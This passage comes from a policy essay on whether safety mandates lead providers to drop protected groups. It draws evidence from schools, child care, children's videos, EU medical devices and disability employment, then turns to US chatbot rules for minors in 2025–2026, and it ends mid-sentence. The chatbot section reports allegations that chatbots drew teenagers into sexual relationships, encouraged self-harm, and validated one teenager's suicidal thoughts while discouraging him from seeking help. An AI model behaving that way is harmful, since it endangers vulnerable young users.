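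The federal law put diverse schools at a further disadvantage because it rated schools on the level of their scores rather than on improvement. Average scores differed widely between racial groups and much less between schools. In most states, the first minimum score would be that of the school at the 20th percentile, which outperforms a fifth of the others. In North Carolina, 88% of Black pupils attended schools where Black pupils' average score was below the school's average. Most schools with enough Black pupils to count as a group would therefore fail, including many with good overall results. Kane and Staiger expected that 50% to 80% of schools in many states might fail under the law.

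The same arithmetic could apply to AI. A chatbot that supports 20 languages and has a 99% chance of passing a safety test in each would pass all 20 tests only 82% of the time. If a single failure brings the full penalty, the company can lower its risk by dropping languages, starting with the ones it is least sure of. To make California's rule fairer, Kane and Staiger suggested paying a school for the share of its pupils whose groups met their targets. Similarly, a separate penalty for each failed language, in proportion to its users, would prevent one weak language from bringing the full penalty.

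### Whether subgroup targets raised scores

Kane and Staiger also looked for a benefit and found none. Under Texas's own subgroup rule in the 1990s, a racial group in a mid-sized school counted separately once it made up 10% of the pupils. This greatly affected ratings, as 42% of schools where 9% of pupils were Latino earned the top rating, compared with fewer than 20% of schools where 10% were.

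In Texas, Latino pupils' scores were no higher just above the threshold than just below it, as they should have been if the rule had made schools work harder for them. Neither Black nor Latino pupils did better just above California's 15% threshold. Kane and Staiger concluded that subgroup targets were counterproductive. The Texas comparison is weaker because schools near the threshold could not be sure in advance whether a group would count, so schools on both sides may have made similar efforts. California's schools had better information, which makes the lack of an effect there more convincing.

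Lauen and Gaddis (2012), in *Shining a Light or Fumbling in the Dark?*, tested the federal law itself and got a more favourable result. They used data from 2000 to 2008 on 1.7 million North Carolina pupils in 1,800 schools to examine how scores changed when a school faced sanctions over a particular group. The threat of sanctions raised the scores of minority and disadvantaged pupils, and the gains were larger in the lowest-achieving schools than in schools close to passing. There was also some evidence of harm to low and high achievers in mathematics, but not in reading.

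The two studies may disagree because the federal law threatened schools with more than the loss of a bonus or a good rating. Lauen and Gaddis's study is better evidence of what a subgroup floor with real penalties can do, but its results come from the same tests that determined the penalties. According to Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?*, scores on such tests often rise dramatically, while scores on other tests of similar material rise only slightly or not at all. Some of the gain in North Carolina may therefore reflect preparation for that particular test.

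Many states stopped using subgroup results in this way after Congress replaced the law in 2015 and gave them more freedom to design their own ratings. Bellwether (2017), an education research organisation, analysed the plans of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and found that under 41 of them subgroup results would have no bearing on most schools' ratings. The states still promised to report the results, so the subgroup floor had largely gone back to being a reporting duty.

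### Pupils who no longer counted

A school can improve its results by changing which pupils count. In the 1996–97 school year, Florida introduced a test that it used to identify low-performing schools, but it did not count the scores of pupils with most kinds of disability. In *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, Figlio and Getzler (2002) used records from six large counties to see whether schools began to classify more children as disabled.

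After the test began, a pupil's chance of having a classification that exempted the school from counting the score rose by an estimated 5.6 percentage points, without correcting for existing trends. That almost certainly overstates the test's effect, because the share of pupils with such a classification was already rising and increased by only 3.5 points, from 7.3% to 10.8%, over the whole study.

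The timing of the change is more persuasive, because reclassification clearly increased at only one point in elementary school, between third and fourth grade, and fourth grade was the first year in which the test counted. That increase was entirely among low-income pupils. When Figlio and Getzler did correct for trends, low-income pupils were still more likely than others to be reclassified after the test began. Schools with many poor pupils, which were the most likely to be close to failing, reclassified low-scoring children more often than wealthier schools did.

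Reclassifying a child is milder than refusing the child, because the child stays in the school and may get extra help. But the school then has less reason to improve that child's reading, and a wrong classification can put the child in the wrong kind of lessons.

Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, studied a similar tactic in Texas in the 1990s, where schools could exempt some pupils from the tests. One weak group could lower a school's rating, so exempting a few low scorers from that group helped the school more than exempting other pupils. Cullen and Reback compared how exemption rates changed for different groups within the same school and found "a moderate degree of strategic behavior".

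No Child Left Behind made both tactics harder, because it counted pupils with disabilities as a group and required schools to test at least 95% of each group. But schools could still influence which pupils stayed. Education Next cites studies in Texas and elsewhere in which some schools raised their scores by making weak pupils repeat ninth grade or even by encouraging them to drop out. Encouraging pupils to leave is probably the closest a public school comes to withdrawing service.

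### Effort moves to pupils near the pass mark

Schools can also neglect some pupils without reclassifying anyone. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and an hour of tutoring adds one point to a pupil's score. A teacher with ten hours can bring five pupils from 58 to 60, which adds five passes, or one pupil from 30 to 40, which adds none.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, found the expected pattern in Chicago. Reading and mathematics scores rose among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the weakest, after the federal law took effect in 2002 and after a similar local reform in 1996. The harm to low achievers in mathematics that Lauen and Gaddis found in North Carolina fits this explanation. They attribute it partly to a system that rewarded the level of pupils' scores instead of their growth.

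This problem can occur inside a subgroup that benefits on average. Suppose a law required a speech recogniser to work acceptably for 80% of children. Its maker would gain most by improving it for children for whom it almost works already. Children with speech disorders might get nothing, even though they belong to the protected group and the company has excluded nobody.

### The Texas limit on special education

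In 2004 the Texas Education Agency began to rate school districts partly on the share of their pupils in special education. A district got the best mark on this measure only if the share was 8.5% or less. The statewide share was then nearly 12%. Over the next 12 years it fell below 9%, while the national share stayed near 13%. In a state with more than five million pupils, a fall of three percentage points amounts to over 150,000 children.

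The Houston Chronicle brought the indicator to public attention in 2016. More than a dozen teachers and administrators told the newspaper they had delayed or denied special education to stay under the 8.5% mark. The state agency denied that the indicator was a cap and attributed the decline to better early teaching, but *The Texas Special Education Cap* (DeMatthews and Knight, 2019) describes a statewide pattern of delayed and denied support.

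In January 2018, the US Department of Education similarly found that Texas had broken federal disability law by failing to ensure that districts identified and evaluated all children who might need special education, and that eligible children received a suitable free education. Some districts had taken steps specifically to reduce the share of pupils they identified. The state legislature had banned limits on that share the year before.

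Texas districts had a reason to identify fewer disabled pupils, Florida schools had a reason to identify more, and both seem to have done so. The Texas indicator was an especially poor measure because a district could improve its mark by serving fewer disabled children, whatever happened to them. An AI mandate could have the same flaw. If a regulator counted harmful conversations only with users whom a chatbot company had identified as minors, the company could improve its figures by identifying fewer minors.

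### How far providers could refuse people

The measured selection in these programmes was mostly modest. The clearest case of large-scale harm is Texas, where the state had directly rewarded low coverage. Some subgroups gained, at least in test scores, when schools faced penalties over their results.

The training centres had far more eligible people than places, so they lost nothing by choosing an easier applicant. A chatbot company can usually serve one more user at little cost and earn something, so it has less reason than a training centre to refuse people who are only slightly harder to serve. It may still refuse those who bring a serious risk of a penalty.

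Public schools could rarely refuse pupils outright, because they had to accept the children who lived in their area. They could relabel a child, exempt a child from a test or pressure a struggling teenager to leave, but they could not stop teaching pupils who were learning English. AI companies can usually withdraw service from a whole subgroup. The gains in North Carolina are therefore good evidence that a floor with penalties can help a subgroup whose provider has to keep serving it, but much weaker evidence of what a company will do if it is free to leave.

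## Minimum standards in markets that providers can leave

Unlike a public school, a day-care centre can close when a rule makes it unprofitable. AI companies mostly have the same freedom. Rules on child care, children's videos, medical devices and the hiring of disabled people give some idea of how businesses use it.

### Staffing rules in American child care

US states license day-care centres and set minimum standards for them, such as how many children each staff member may look after and how much education the director needs. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, studied what happened as states changed these rules, using national censuses of child-care businesses from 1987, 1992 and 1997. They measured quality by whether a centre was accredited by a national association of early-childhood teachers, whose standards are higher than most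 states'.

Hotz and Xiao followed the same local child-care markets, and where possible the same centres, over time. They did this because comparing strict states with lax ones would be misleading, since a rich state may have both stricter rules and better centres. The results could still be misleading if states tightened their rules just when something else in their child-care markets was changing.

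When a state reduced the number of children allowed per worker by one, the average local market lost about 9% to 11% of its childcare centres. Requiring directors to have another year of education reduced the number of centres by about 3% to 4%. The losses were concentrated in lower-income areas, while quality rose mostly in higher-income areas.

Suppose a childcare worker costs $36,000 a year and looks after six children, which comes to $6,000 per child. If the state lowers the limit to five children per worker, the cost rises to $7,200 per child. Parents in a wealthy suburb may pay the extra $1,200 and get a better centre, but in a poor district so many may leave that the centre closes. Almost all of this cost depends on the number of children, so a minimum standard can drive out providers whose customers can't pay more, even without a large fixed cost.

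A market that loses a tenth of its centres may lose fewer than a tenth of its places, because the remaining centres may grow. Evidence on staffing makes it less likely that they fully made up the difference. *Minimum Quality Regulations and the Demand for Child Care Labor* (Makridis, 2021) found that stricter limits on group sizes and staffing ratios led to fewer online job advertisements and shifted centres towards less qualified applicants, contrary to the rules' purpose.

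Whether children are safer overall depends partly on where the excluded ones go. In *Accidents Will Happen?*, a study of accidental injuries and deaths among young children, Currie and Hotz (2004) found that requiring more educated directors reduced injuries but also pushed some children out of regulated care, which put them at higher risk. A minimum standard can therefore make a group safer on average while making some of its members less safe. An evaluation limited to licensed centres would miss those children, just as studies of surgery patients missed the people surgeons had turned away.

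### Children's videos after the YouTube settlement

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires online services to get parents' consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. In September 2019 Google and its subsidiary YouTube agreed to pay $170 million to settle claims that they had tracked viewers of children's channels without consent. The settlement also required YouTube to build a system for channel owners to identify their child-directed videos (Collins, *FTC Reaches Landmark Settlement Regarding Kids’ Privacy*). In January 2020 YouTube stopped showing personalised advertisements on videos "made for kids" and restricted features such as playlists and subscriber notifications.

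This privacy rule made each view by a child worth less money but did not require better videos. Channel owners could respond by making videos for other audiences. In the one-year model, the rule lowered the margin rather than raising the cost of compliance.

Johnson, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *COPPAcalypse?*, studied 5,066 top American channels. Their difference-in-differences design compared channels that made children's videos with channels that did not. The published version of *COPPAcalypse?* reports that, relative to the others, the children's channels:

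- produced 18% less content and shifted towards videos for other audiences;
- saw their share of original content fall by 9% and their manual captioning by 28%;
- received viewer ratings that were 9% lower;
- lost 20% of their views.

Both production and viewing became more concentrated among the largest children's channels. Captioning fell, so deaf children probably lost more than hearing ones, although the settlement had nothing to do with disability.

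The size of the drop in output is less certain than the direction. An earlier version of the paper on Johnson and colleagues' project page put it at 13%, though both versions estimated a 20% fall in views. The change may also have affected the comparison channels. An 18% relative fall could mean, for instance, that children's channels produced 10% less while the others produced 10% more. If the others grew because advertisers moved their money to them, the estimate overstates what children lost. The pandemic may also have altered children's viewing more than adults', since it began to close American schools two months after the change.

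YouTube promised $100 million over three years to encourage more videos for children, according to PBS's *How YouTube is tweaking what its kid viewers see*. Output still fell, although it might have fallen further without the money.

Campaigners who had complained about YouTube blame the company. The Center for Digital Democracy argues that Google chose a way of complying that left independent creators to bear the consequences. Fairplay's *What Changes at YouTube Mean For Kids* adds that Google had been profiting illegally from children's personal data. If so, the earlier supply of videos was larger than a lawful market would have paid for, and enforcing the law was bound to reduce it somewhat. That is a good reason not to treat every lost video as a harm, but it doesn't explain why the remaining videos would be worse.

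YouTube continued to serve children, but its suppliers partly withdrew. Similarly, if a mandate reduced what AI tutoring companies earn from each child, they might move to adult education even if the developer of the underlying model stayed in the children's market.

### Medical devices for children and rare diseases

The EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and has applied it since May 2021. Vrana and Dehn (2022), in *Medical Device Regulation and its impact on children with congenital heart disease*, list its new requirements, including closer monitoring of devices after sale, more reporting of malfunctions and more complex certification. For all but the simplest devices, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Devices that had been on sale for decades needed new certificates too.

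The regulation is a general floor and does not single out children. But much of the cost of certification is the same for a device that a few hundred children need as for one that hospitals buy by the thousand. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission paid for, asked manufacturers what they had spent. The median was €100,000 for an initial product certificate and €30,000 a year to maintain it. A certificate lasts at most five years, so these figures imply roughly €50,000 a year. That adds €500 to the cost of each device if the manufacturer sells 100 a year, and €5 if it sells 10,000. (One certificate may cover several related devices, in which case the cost of each is lower.)

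#### Manufacturers' answers

In the same survey, 73 of 152 manufacturers said they had stopped supplying some devices to the EU since 2021. Asked for their main reasons, 46 of the 73 said a product's revenue did not justify the cost of getting it reapproved. Manufacturers could give several reasons, and some of those reasons had little to do with the regulation. Of the 73, 16 said they were replacing devices with newer ones, and 14 mentioned products at the end of their life cycle.

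Only five of the 73 manufacturers said that devices for rare conditions or niche uses were affected. This is weak evidence that small groups of patients lost little, because the figure counts manufacturers instead of devices, and the survey does not show how many of the 73 made such devices. If only ten did, half of them dropped at least one. The official definition of an "orphan" device is also narrow. The condition must affect no more than 12,000 people in the EU per year, and alternatives must be insufficient or the device must offer an expected benefit over them. A small heart valve for children with a fairly common defect might not qualify.

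The survey can't show how common withdrawal is either. The organisers distributed it widely through trade associations and social media, so they do not know how many companies received it and did not respond. Manufacturers who want lighter rules also have a reason to reply and to blame the regulation.

#### Devices that doctors can no longer get

Hospitals and doctors also report problems obtaining devices. An earlier part of the project, the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2025), received usable answers from 55 health providers. In the previous six months, 45% had trouble obtaining devices for reasons connected with the regulation. Their examples included devices for children's heart catheterisation and for newborns. The institute notes that the sample is not representative and that the problem varies across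 Europe. In a survey by the BioMed Alliance, a group of European medical societies, 53% of respondents had found certain devices were no longer available. Problems seemed particularly common with devices for children, for rare conditions and in unusual sizes.

These surveys mix permanent withdrawals with temporary shortages. A list of every device on sale before and after the regulation, sorted by patient group, would show which devices each group lost, but the EU had no complete public register when the regulation took effect. The evidence of actual withdrawals therefore comes mostly from doctors who noticed that particular products were gone. In Trinity College Dublin's *Medical device regulation challenges put children's surgeries at risk*, the children's cardiologist Damien Kenny reports that several important devices have left the market and that their loss is already limiting treatment.

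Continued sales outside the EU are the best sign that the regulation caused some of these losses. In an open letter, ERKNet (2023), a European network for rare kidney diseases, wrote that manufacturers were withdrawing low-volume devices from the EU but tended to keep selling them elsewhere. Manufacturers would more likely withdraw an obsolete or dangerous product everywhere. However, the letter gives clinicians' general impression and doesn't include a count of devices.

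Doctors can sometimes replace a missing children's device with one made for adults. Children's heart specialists already rely heavily on such "off-label" use, meaning use for a purpose the device is not approved for. *Orphan and paediatric medical devices in Europe* (Melvin, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends ways to keep devices available for both approved and off-label uses. If a stricter minimum standard drives a children's device off the market and doctors turn to an adult one, the rule may leave those children with a less suitable product.

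#### The EU's response through 2026

The EU first gave manufacturers more time. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions of the transition period to a shortage of capacity at notified bodies. In 2023 the EU moved the deadlines for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. In 2024 it issued guidance on clinical evidence for orphan devices. These measures helped companies that intended to stay, but postponing a cost does little to keep a device on the market if its sales will never cover that cost.

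Cardiologists kept pressing for a permanent change. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) called on the Commission to revise the regulation, complaining among other things that it offered no special regulatory pathways. (Rules for children's medicines, by contrast, combine duties with rewards.)

In its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, published on 16 December 2025, the Commission accepts that the cost of the transition "led to the discontinuation of certain devices intended for small groups of patients", according to MedTech Dive. This carries more weight than the same complaint from a manufacturer, because the Commission had proposed the rules itself. Under some conditions, the proposal would exempt orphan devices that were previously on the market lawfully from a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a device meets the rules. Notified bodies would also have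 to give priority to orphan devices.

An official evaluation found unnecessary costs and delays in patients' access to devices, according to a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). Parliament's health committee later approved amendments that leave the proposal largely intact (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In late November, Redacción Médica reported that the full Parliament would vote in December (*La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, must also agree, so the relief for orphan devices is not yet law as of 5 December 2026.

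More than nine years have passed since the EU adopted the regulation. The exemption might bring back some old devices, but only if a manufacturer still has the production line and wants to return to the market. Patients with rare diseases would also get devices that have passed fewer new checks than other people's. That may well be better for them than having no device, but it would sacrifice part of what the minimum standard was supposed to achieve.

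### Disabled workers after the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 bans employers from discriminating against disabled people in hiring, firing and pay. Employers must also make "reasonable accommodations", such as changing a work schedule or buying special equipment, unless this would cause undue hardship. The employment rules took effect in July 1992 for employers with at least 25 workers and in July 1994 for those with at least 15.

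Employers are not required to hire a particular number of disabled people, so they can lower their costs by quietly hiring fewer. Two well-known studies concluded that employers did hire fewer.

In *The Wage and Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act*, DeLeire (2000) used a large household survey covering 1986 to 1995. After the law passed, the employment rate of disabled men was on average 7.2 percentage points lower than before, relative to other men, while their relative wages did not change. In *Consequences of Employment Protection?*, Acemoglu and Angrist (2001) used a different national survey and found that employment fell sharply among disabled men of all working ages and disabled women under 40 after the law took effect.

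The decline could have had other causes, even though its timing fits the law. More disabled people were also receiving government benefits, which can reduce the incentive or need to work. Acemoglu and Angrist concluded that benefits alone did not explain the decline. They also found larger effects in medium-sized firms than in small ones, many of which were exempt, and in states where workers had filed more discrimination charges under the law. Both patterns fit the explanation that the law caused the decline, although a weak job market might also lead more workers to file charges.

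#### Did employment fall, or did the group change?

Hotchkiss (2004), in *A Closer Look at the Employment Impact of the Americans with Disabilities Act*, offers a different explanation. Hotchkiss found that disabled people who were in the labour force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one, did not become less likely to be employed. The overall employment rate fell because a smaller share of disabled people were in the labour force. Hotchkiss attributes this mainly to people already outside the labour force who would previously have counted as non-disabled but now reported a disability. Surveys usually identify disabled people by asking whether a health problem limits their work, and people's answers can change even if their health doesn't. Stricter welfare rules and more generous disability benefits may have encouraged more people to report a disability.

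The effect on the figures can be large. Suppose 400 of 1,000 disabled people have jobs. If another 100 people without jobs start to describe themselves as disabled, the employment rate falls from 40% to 36%, although nobody has been fired or turned down for a job.

Jolls and Prescott (2004), in *Disaggregating Employment Protection*, learned more by comparing states. Some states already had laws much like the Act, so it changed little there. Others had banned discrimination against disabled people without requiring accommodations, and a few had no such law for private employers. If the Act reduced employment, the drop should be larger in states where the Act changed the law more.

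Immediately after the Act, employment fell in the states where the duty to accommodate was new. Jolls and Prescott attribute this to the cost of accommodation rather than to fear of being sued for firing someone. The longer decline did not follow the legal differences between states, so they suggest it may have had other causes. The comparison between states is better evidence than the national trend, because changes in federal benefits would have affected all the states. Reclassification could still explain the initial fall if it was more common where the duty was new, but there is no obvious reason why it would have been.

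The Act probably reduced the hiring of disabled people for a while, and the larger and longer decline is weak evidence against the Act. Employers may have overestimated the cost of accommodation at first, which could explain a temporary effect. An AI company might similarly shut a group out when a mandate is new and its demands are unclear, then readmit the group after seeing how regulators apply it. A study of the first year alone could therefore exaggerate a mandate's lasting effect.

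### When a duty to accommodate reduces demand

Jolls (2000), in *Accommodation Mandates*, explains why such a duty can help one group and hurt another. She considers benefits that employers must provide to an identifiable group, such as disabled people or women, rather than to all workers. The effect on the group depends on whether employers can pay its members less and whether they can avoid hiring them.

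Suppose a disabled worker produces and earns $20 an hour, and an accommodation costs the employer $2 an hour and is worth $3 an hour to the worker. Three situations are possible.

- *The employer can cut the worker's pay.* The wage falls to $18, so the employer is no worse off. The worker gets $18 plus an accommodation worth $3, which makes the job more attractive than before, and employment can rise. If the accommodation were worth only $1 to the worker, the job would become less attractive and employment would fall.
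- *Equal pay is enforced but equal hiring is not.* The employer now pays $22 in total for work worth $20, so it hires fewer disabled people. This happens however much they value the accommodation.
- *Both are enforced.* The employer can neither cut the worker's pay nor turn the worker away. Owners, customers or other employees bear the cost, and the group gains.

Jolls expected the Act to produce the second situation. Disabled people often do the same jobs as others, so they can easily show unequal pay. A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether disability was the reason. The theory thus predicts lower employment and no fall in relative wages, which is what DeLeire reported. For benefits aimed at women, such as maternity leave, Jolls expected the first situation more often, because many women work in mostly female occupations and have few men to compare their pay with.

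Chatbots for minors seem closest to the second situation. A provider usually charges teenagers the same as adults, often nothing, so it cannot recover the cost of extra safeguards from teenagers, even if their parents would pay for them. Unless a law forbids it, the provider may also refuse to serve teenagers. The theory therefore predicts less service for teenagers, though how much less depends on the cost of the safeguards. A safeguard that adds a fraction of a cent per conversation would matter far less than $2 on a $20 wage.

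The theory also suggests that a separate paid version could reduce withdrawal, because its price could rise with the cost. But it would help only families who can afford it, which is a concern because the child-care centres that disappeared were mostly in poorer areas.

### Group size, fixed costs and recognising the group

The cases differ in ways that should affect how easily a provider gives up a group.

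| Case | Size of the group | Main cost of the rule | How providers recognise the group | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child care | Large | Staff for each child | By age | Some centres closed, mostly in poorer areas |
| Children's videos | Large | Lost revenue per view | By the type of video | Less output and a shift to other audiences |
| Medical devices | Often very small | Certification, largely fixed | By the device's stated purpose | Some manufacturers dropped devices |
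| Disabled workers | Large but varied | Accommodation for some workers | Sometimes hard to tell | Probably less hiring for a while |

The device case fits the one-year model's prediction that small groups with high fixed costs are the most likely to lose service completely. For children with a rare heart defect, one manufacturer's decision may remove the only suitable catheter. For most families, losing a tenth of day-care centres means a longer drive or a waiting list. Among AI users, speakers of a small language more closely resemble the heart patients, and English-speaking teenagers the day-care children. But the device evidence is the least exact of the four, because nobody has measured how the chance of withdrawal changes with the number of patients.

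A group's size only partly protects it from losing service. Children are an enormous audience, but makers of children's videos still cut back when each view earned less. A provider considers whether serving the group is more profitable than the next-best use of the same staff and money. An AI company with limited computing capacity could therefore find a large group of non-paying teenagers less attractive than a much smaller group of business customers.

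When a rule applies to a product instead of a person, a provider can stop serving the protected group without identifying its members. A manufacturer can stop selling a children's catheter without identifying sick children, and a video maker can stop making videos for children without checking anyone's age. An employer, however, may not know which applicants are disabled, so it can avoid only those whose disability is visible or suspected, for example because of a long gap in employment. A company could avoid a mandate for AI products "designed for children" as easily as the video maker could avoid its rule, by relabelling the product for a general audience. Relabelling would not avoid a mandate that covers any service with many child users, but the company would then have to find out which users are children, and it could use that information to exclude them.

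## Chatbots and minors in the United States, 2025 to 2026

Companion chatbots, which simulate a friend, partner or confidant, are the most direct AI test so far of whether safety mandates drive providers away from a group. In 2025 California's legislature passed a safety standard for companion chatbots offered to minors. The governor vetoed it, fearing it would amount to a ban. Within months, two well-known companies stopped minors from chatting with their AI characters anyway.

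### California's AB 1064 and the fear of a total ban

AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. The California Assembly's analysis, *Governor's Veto* (2025), lists the behaviours covered: encouraging a child to engage in self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, or to harm others or break the law; offering unsupervised therapy; discouraging a child from seeking help; engaging in sexual conversations; and putting flattery ahead of accuracy and safety, or engagement ahead of preventing the other behaviours listed.

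The bill defined a companion chatbot as one that remembers users to personalise conversations, asks unprompted questions about their emotions, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. General-purpose assistants that behave this way would also have counted.

The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media sponsored the bill. It reported that nearly three-quarters of teenagers had tried AI companions by May 2025, and that about a third of users described negative experiences, such as discomfort with what the chatbot did. In its own tests, products including Meta AI and Character.AI easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice. Common Sense Media argued that the harm came from companies deliberately designing chatbots to simulate intimacy. If so, a company could comply by changing the design, without excluding anyone.

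The opponents, led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that companies could not separate the harmful behaviour from the underlying model. A chatbot's answer about losing weight might help most teenagers but encourage one with an eating disorder, which the chatbot cannot know about unless the user mentions it. They also asked how a chatbot should put factual accuracy ahead of a child's beliefs when a seven-year-old asks about Santa Claus. They concluded that the provider of a general-purpose chatbot could comply only by banning everyone under 18.

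Five business groups asked for a veto in a letter, CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025). They predicted that developers would not release chatbots in California without "intrusive and privacy-violating age verification processes", because some children would foreseeably lie about their age or get around restrictions. The letter is weak evidence of what companies would have done, because its signatories cited no company's plans and represented businesses that wanted the bill to fail. Their highest estimate of lost state revenue, $40 billion a year, assumes that the bill would effectively ban most practical AI tools in California or restrict them to a tiny share of users.

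The opponents had a stronger argument about the phrase "foreseeably capable". If a chatbot gives a prohibited answer once in a million replies and minors receive five million replies a day, they receive about five prohibited answers a day, and a company that has measured the rate can hardly call them unforeseeable. A court might have read the phrase more leniently and tolerated very rare failures, but a company could not have counted on that.

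In the one-year model, such a test keeps p1, the chance of a penalty after improvement, high. Suppose an adverse finding costs $20 million for the invented company with two million users in the protected group. If safeguards cut the chance of a finding from 0.6 to 0.1, improving earns $3.7 million and is the best choice. If the chance stays at 0.6 however good the safeguards are, improving loses $6.3 million, doing nothing loses $4 million and withdrawing loses only $0.3 million, so the company has little reason to try to meet the standard.

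Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. In his veto message, *Governor's Veto*, he wrote that he supported the bill's aim but feared that its broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and promised to work on another bill the following year. He also pointed to SB 243, a milder law signed shortly before. It requires chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, remind minors that they are talking to a machine, and take measures against sexually explicit material for minors.

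### What Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI did without the law

Character.AI lets people create fictional characters and talk with them. In late October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It cited news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might encounter, and about how open-ended chat might affect them even if content filters worked perfectly. The second concern suggests the company doubted that better filters would be enough. Character.AI removed its main feature for under-18s but didn't close their accounts, and they could still make videos and stories with the characters.

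The company was also under legal pressure. In a Florida case, since settled, the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn him into a sexual and romantic relationship. A Texas family alleged that a chatbot had encouraged their 17-year-old autistic son to harm himself. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered several companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess and limit their chatbots' risks to children.

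In October 2025, Meta announced plans for controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters (Mosseri and Wang, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). In January 2026, it instead suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready, according to Reuters (*Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally*, 2026).

A Meta spokesperson quoted in Ammon News' *Meta is stopping teens from chatting with its AI characters* said the company was already developing new characters for adults and teenagers, and did not want to build parental controls for the old characters and then again for the new ones. In the model's terms, the fixed cost was not worth paying for a product that Meta would soon replace. That reason is plausible, but the announcement also came days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta had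 exposed children to sexual exploitation (Fortune, 2026).

The suspension covered teen accounts and people who said they were adults but whom Meta suspected, based on its software, of being teenagers. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* reports that teenagers kept access to Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Meta gave no date for the characters' return but said the new versions would be limited to topics such as sports and education.

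Meta does not appear to have restored access as of 5 December 2026. Its more recent changes concern the assistant. In October it let parents see which topics their children had asked about in the Meta AI app, but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). To a teenager, a pause of more than ten months looks much like a withdrawal, even if Meta still intends to end it.

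OpenAI continued to serve teenagers. In O’Leary (2026), *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, the company describes ChatGPT for Teens, a version it had just launched with study tools and safeguards that users cannot turn off. ChatGPT automatically puts users into this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. In conversations with minors, OpenAI's rules forbid ChatGPT to engage romantically, encourage emotional dependence or claim to be human or sentient. Parents can manage key settings and receive warnings in high-risk situations.

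The differences between the three products may explain much of the difference. Without simulated relationships, Character.AI would lose most of its appeal, but ChatGPT could still help with homework. OpenAI says that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. Those teenagers may also use it for emotional support. Meta could remove its characters, the riskier product, without losing all its teenage users because it could keep the assistant.

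ChatGPT still serves teenagers, but it is not necessarily safer for them than a chatbot that excludes them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

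### Why these decisions cannot isolate the effect of a mandate

AB 1064 never became law, so none of these companies was complying with it, but they did face legal pressure from lawsuits, a federal inquiry, the milder SB 243 and the prospect of the new bill that Newsom had promised. Character.AI might have excluded minors because it expected a stricter law, feared another lawsuit, or had concluded that the product was harmful to them, and its announcement would have been the same in each case.

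The companies also changed their policies everywhere at once, which leaves no comparison group. Meta, for example, suspended its characters worldwide. The studies of child care and disabled workers, by contrast, could compare states where the law changed with states where it did not. With only three companies, any difference in their responses could come from their products, finances or managers.

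The decisions show that companies may exclude minors from a risky product even without a specific safety standard for them, so attributing every exclusion after 2027 to the new state laws would exaggerate the laws' effect. The veto did not preserve minors' access to character chat at Character.AI and Meta. It may have helped preserve their access to general assistants, the main concern of the bill's opponents, but OpenAI's investment in a version for teenagers suggests that the company had its own reasons to keep serving minors.

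Age checks also spread without AB 1064, apparently because of lawsuits and public criticism. Meta was using age prediction by January 2026, and OpenAI was rolling out new age-verification technology that month. The business groups had predicted that the bill would force developers to adopt such checks.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The company had ended open-ended chat for minors nearly a year earlier, but the timing does not show that losing teenage users caused the bankruptcy. It had also faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors, and separating the causes would require an estimate of the revenue it lost from teenagers.

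### California's 2026 law

The chatbot safety plans, time limits and audits that California adopted in September 2026 are all in SB 1119, which legislators named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Newsom signed it and 12 other child-safety bills on 10 September (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Legislators had also advanced a parallel bill, AB 2023, but set it aside in August (LegiScan, 2026, *CA AB2023*).

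The new law grew out of the earlier dispute. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill in 2025, but in January 2026 the company joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Other child-safety groups objected to making such rules by ballot, and the partners dropped the measure. Legislators then used the measure's framework as a starting point, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

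The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator that admits minors to:

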